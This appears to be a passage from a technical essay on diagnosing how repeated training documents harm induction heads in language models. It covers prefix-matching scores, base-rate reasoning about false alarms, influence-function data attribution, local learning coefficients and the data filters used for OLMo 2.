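1. Repetition across training lowers the prefix-matching score.
2. This model has a low prefix-matching score.
3. Therefore, repetition across training damaged this model.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because other things can also lower the score. The premises are shakier than they look, too.

The first premise is not always true. Hernandez and colleagues found disproportionate damage to prefix matching only at the lower repeated-token fractions. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, extra copies had the opposite effect. The researchers chose the training samples that most encouraged induction heads, up to 10% of the samples they examined, and inserted a second copy of each, which made the heads form sooner. Two copies are far fewer than the harmful repeat counts, but the result shows that duplicates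 of the right kind can raise a model's score.

The second premise needs a standard for what counts as a low score. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports scores for four Pythia models under ordinary training: 0.432 at 14 million parameters, 0.472 at 31 million, 0.304 at 70 million and 0.508 at 160 million. A threshold of 0.4 would flag the 70-million-parameter model, which has no known fault. The scores come from the end of different training windows, so timing may explain part of the variation. But differences in timing also affect a developer who compares one snapshot with another model's published score.

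The table lists other causes of a low score and a way to check for each.

| Other cause | Why the score is low | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Too little training | The heads have not formed yet | Compare with a clean run at the same step |
| Little repetition within contexts | The text gives the heads little practice | Count recurring token pairs in the corpus |
| Architecture | The design makes the heads hard or impossible to form | Train the same design on clean data |
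| Other heads taking over | The developer is tracking only one head | Score every head |
| Ordinary fluctuation | The score moves up and down after the heads form | Score several snapshots |

Some of these causes can produce large changes. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, the score climbed steeply between steps 1,200 and 2,000, so two snapshots a few hundred steps apart could lead to very different conclusions. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's score fell by 0.26 during an experiment and the head stopped behaving like an induction head. Other heads grew stronger, but someone tracking only that one would have seen what looked like serious damage.

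Training the same architecture on clean data tests whether the architecture is at fault and also controls for most of the other causes. But it takes as much compute as the suspect run, and if the clean run has a lower held-out loss, the developer already knows the data are at fault without measuring any heads.

### How often an alarm would be right

If a fault is rare, even a fairly accurate test can raise mostly false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of training runs contain harmful repetition, and that a low prefix-matching score raises an alarm in 90% of those runs and in 10% of the others. About 68% of the alarms would then be false.

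Among 1,000 runs, 50 have the fault, and the alarm goes off in 45 of them. It also goes off in 95 of the 950 runs without the fault. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

$$\frac{45}{45+95}\approx 0.32$$

or 32%. A more sensitive test hardly helps. If the alarm caught all 50 faulty runs, the figure would rise only to 34%. Halving the false alarms would raise it to 49%, so ruling out the other causes of a low score is worth more than measuring the score more sensitively.

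A second test with the same error rates would raise the chance to 81% if both tests were positive, but only if their errors were independent. The copying test and the prefix-matching score are not independent, because an undertrained model does badly on both. A duplicate count is a better second test because the amount of training has no effect on it.

No one has published real figures for how often training runs contain harmful repetition or how often healthy models have low scores. If a team already knows that its deduplication step failed, the starting probability of harmful repetition is far above 5%, and a low score is much more convincing.

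### Tracing a circuit back to its data

None of the signals inside the model identifies the documents responsible. *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, first released in January 2026, comes closest to doing so. Its method uses a statistical tool called an influence function to estimate how much each training sample strengthened or weakened a particular attention head.

An influence function estimates how some measurement of a trained model would change if one training sample counted slightly more.

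1. Suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss. Now add a small extra amount ε of the loss on one sample, z.
2. The best weights move by approximately $-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$. Here $\nabla L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ. Where it curves steeply, the weights move less.
3. A measurement f changes by its own gradient multiplied by this movement. Dividing by ε gives the influence of the sample:

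$$I(z)=-\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

Suppose a model has a single parameter, the curvature is 4, the gradient of the sample's loss is −2 and the gradient of f is 3. The sample's influence on f is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5, so giving the sample an extra weight of 0.01 would raise f by about 0.015.

To apply this to one induction head, the researchers use only that head's weights. They choose f to measure how much the head raises the score of the token it should copy when a sequence of random tokens repeats. This measure reflects the head's output as well as its attention.

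The main obstacle is the size of the curvature matrix H. One head in the 14-million-parameter model has 8,192 query and key weights, so their part of H has about 67 million entries. The researchers use an approximation called EK-FAC, which replaces this part with two smaller matrices, totaling about 20,000 entries, and a list of 8,192 corrections.

Researchers scored the influence of every training sample from the period when induction heads form. For the 14-million-parameter model, this was about a million samples from steps 1,000 to 1,999, under 1% of the full run. A tenth of the samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence. The highest-ranked samples contained a lot of internal repetition. They included XML files, code, mathematical typesetting and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg".

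Influence scores are only estimates, so the researchers tested them by retraining the models. The heads formed later or more weakly when the highest-ranked samples were excluded from the weight updates, and sooner when extra copies of those samples were added. Excluding or adding the same number of random samples had little effect. The high-ranked samples also had a stronger effect than a control set matched for repeated word sequences, entropy and type of text, so simple repetition did not fully explain their influence.

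The paper shows these results as curves without exact effect sizes, but it gives figures for a related experiment with synthetic text. The researchers had a language model extract patterns from the 2,000 highest-ranked samples for the smallest Pythia model and write programs to generate more text with those patterns. They then inserted this text into the training data while the heads were forming.

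| Model size (parameters) | Synthetic samples added | Score without them | Score with them | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12.3% |
| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | +10.8% |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | +15.8% |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | +9.8% |

Each increase is about 0.05, much smaller than the 0.2 gap between the 70- and 160-million-parameter models under ordinary training. For the largest model, patterns from its own samples raised the score by only 2.6%, less than patterns from the smallest model did. So a developer might be able to use a small model to find useful samples for a larger one.

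These experiments changed how quickly the heads formed more than how strong they became. Models trained with some samples excluded and models trained with extra copies eventually reached similar scores. The smallest model's score kept rising even when the researchers excluded 95% of the samples in one period. A shortage of helpful samples would therefore be more likely to delay induction heads than to leave them weak at the end of a long run.

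### Could the method find repeated documents?

The researchers did not test their method on a heavily duplicated corpus. They retrained models using the samples that help induction heads, whereas repeated documents that damage the heads should have negative scores. There are good reasons to doubt that the negative scores would be reliable.

An influence function estimates the effect of a small change to the training data. One more copy of an ordinary document may do no harm, while 100 copies do a lot. Multiplying the estimate for one copy by 100 would miss that harm, and scaling the estimate in proportion to the number of copies couldn't reproduce harm that rises and then falls as copies are added.

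Memorisation could also make the documents look harmless at a late snapshot. Once a model predicts a document almost perfectly, its gradient on that document is close to zero, and so is the document's estimated influence. Scoring the documents with earlier snapshots might avoid this, but the developer would have to know roughly when the damage began.

The mathematics assumes that the weights have settled at a minimum, which is not true early in training, when induction heads form. The retraining experiments are reassuring because the rankings still identified useful samples, but they covered only models with up to 160 million parameters. The researchers also traced samples for OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain them to check the rankings. Tracing took 384 GPU-hours for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 11.6 for the smallest Pythia model.

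A developer who suspects a particular pool could remove its extra copies and retrain a small model. This tests the whole pool at once, so the developer does not have to assume that the effects of single copies add up. But the harmful range of repeat counts depends on model size, so the developer would have to raise the count for the smaller model. Influence scores would be more useful when the developer has no particular pool in mind, for example if a model copies badly but its corpus contains few duplicates.

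### Measuring how complicated a head is

Another approach is to look for signs that a head has started to memorise. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) measures how precisely a head's weights must be set for the model to keep its current loss. A head that follows a simple rule should need less precision than one that stores many separate phrases.

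The measure starts with the volume V(t) of weight settings, near the current ones, that keep the loss within a tolerance t of its present value. The local learning coefficient describes how quickly this volume shrinks as the tolerance halves:

$$\lambda=-\lim_{t\to0}\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

Suppose the loss depends on one weight and rises with the square of its distance from the best value. A tolerance of t then lets the weight vary over a range of length 2√t. Halving the tolerance multiplies this range by about 0.71, which gives a coefficient of 0.5. If the weight had no effect on the loss, the range would not shrink and the coefficient would be 0. Wang and colleagues refine the measure by letting only one head's weights vary, or by measuring the loss on a particular kind of text. They can't measure the volume directly, so they sample settings close to the current weights and record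 how much the loss rises on average.

Wang and colleagues tracked a coefficient for each attention head during the training of two-layer transformers without MLPs. Induction heads ended training with low coefficients, and heads that memorised common phrases had higher ones. In the second layer, heads with higher coefficients tended to have memorised more phrases. The shape of the coefficient's curve over training also differed between types of head, so the researchers could group the heads by type from the curves alone.

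The coefficient might reveal the displacement that Hernandez and colleagues suspected. If repeated documents turn an induction head into a memorising head, its coefficient should rise relative to those of the other induction heads. Calculating the coefficient on the repeated pool might also show which heads the model relies on for that text. Wang and colleagues calculated it on computer code and distinguished two induction heads whose coefficients were nearly identical on ordinary text. They don't report an experiment with repeated data.

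Healthy models also contain memorising heads, so a high coefficient alone does not show a fault. Heads also change roles in ordinary training. In these models, some first-layer heads gradually lost simple phrases as they began to support second-layer heads. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the estimates more than their exact values, which also depend on the questionable assumption that training has reached a minimum. In larger models, much of the memorisation could also happen in the MLPs, outside the heads.

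### Faults that developers have found

Developers rarely publish the faults they find in their data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on the OLMo 2 language models, is an exception. While the previous version was training, the loss had spiked and, more often, so had the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient). Large spikes in the gradient norm often came shortly before spikes in the loss.

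The developers looked at the training batches where the spikes occurred. Many contained documents in which a short sequence of tokens repeated many times in a row. But the same sequences also appeared in batches without spikes. A sequence could coincide with a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one trained on the same data, or stop doing so after the developers shuffled the data.

They responded by removing documents in which a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens repeated at least 32 times. During training, they also excluded any remaining repeated sequences from the loss. This eliminated many, but not all, of the gradient spikes and had no effect on a slow growth in the gradient norm. The other seven changes the report lists for improving stability concerned the model's design, starting weights or training settings.

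This was repetition within a context, so it isn't an example of the fault that Hernandez and colleagues studied. But they suggested a possible connection, in which a model memorises an easy batch in a single step and shows a very brief double descent that looks like a spike. The OLMo 2 results don't test this idea.

The spikes were useful because each occurred at a particular step, which led the developers to a particular batch. When copies of a document are scattered through a run, the damage builds up gradually and there may be no single batch to inspect. A falling prefix-matching score would have the same limitation.

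Spikes have other causes too. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces them to Adam, a common method for updating a model's weights. A 187-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had several spikes with a default setting of Adam, and changing it made them less frequent. Healthy runs can also look suspicious. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on the model that preceded K2-Horizon, describes a gradient norm that drifted upwards until about the middle of training and then fell.

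The OLMo 2 report mentions another data fault, which the developers found by reading samples, without needing a training signal. Some of their code data consisted of binary files or files of mostly numbers. They removed any document in which one word made up more than 30% of the text, or the two most common words made up more than 50%.

The spike filter may also remove some of the text that helps induction heads form, since it targets text like the "Aczg" string. A copying test on models trained with and without the filter would show whether this harms copying. Neither the gradient norm nor a duplicate count could detect this side effect.

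### When it helps to look inside

A developer who has the training text should start by counting how often each document appears. This needs no trained model and identifies the repeated documents directly. If the count finds repeats in or near the harmful range, removing most of the copies is sensible even if no one has measured their effect on the heads. The count can miss loosely matching copies. It can also miss repeats created by the data loader, so the developer should also count the documents the training program actually uses.

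The copying test is worth adding because copying can get much worse while held-out loss barely changes. It takes little compute, since it only requires the loss on a repeated passage, preferably one of random tokens. It can detect this kind of damage without examining the model's internals, so there is no need to find any induction heads first.

Examining the model's internals becomes more useful once the model has failed the test. The prefix-matching score could help distinguish a working circuit under interference from a damaged one, which might take longer to recover once the repeats stop. Whether it does is unknown, so for now a developer would have to continue training briefly without the repeats and see whether copying improves.

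Someone who has a released model but not its training text can't count duplicates. A low prefix-matching score would be weak evidence of duplication, because there is usually no clean version of the same model for comparison. It is better to generate a large amount of text and look for long passages that also appear on the web. Kandpal and colleagues found that models reproduce heavily duplicated text far more often, so such passages are good candidates for duplication. They also give the investigator specific text to search for, which a weak induction head does not.
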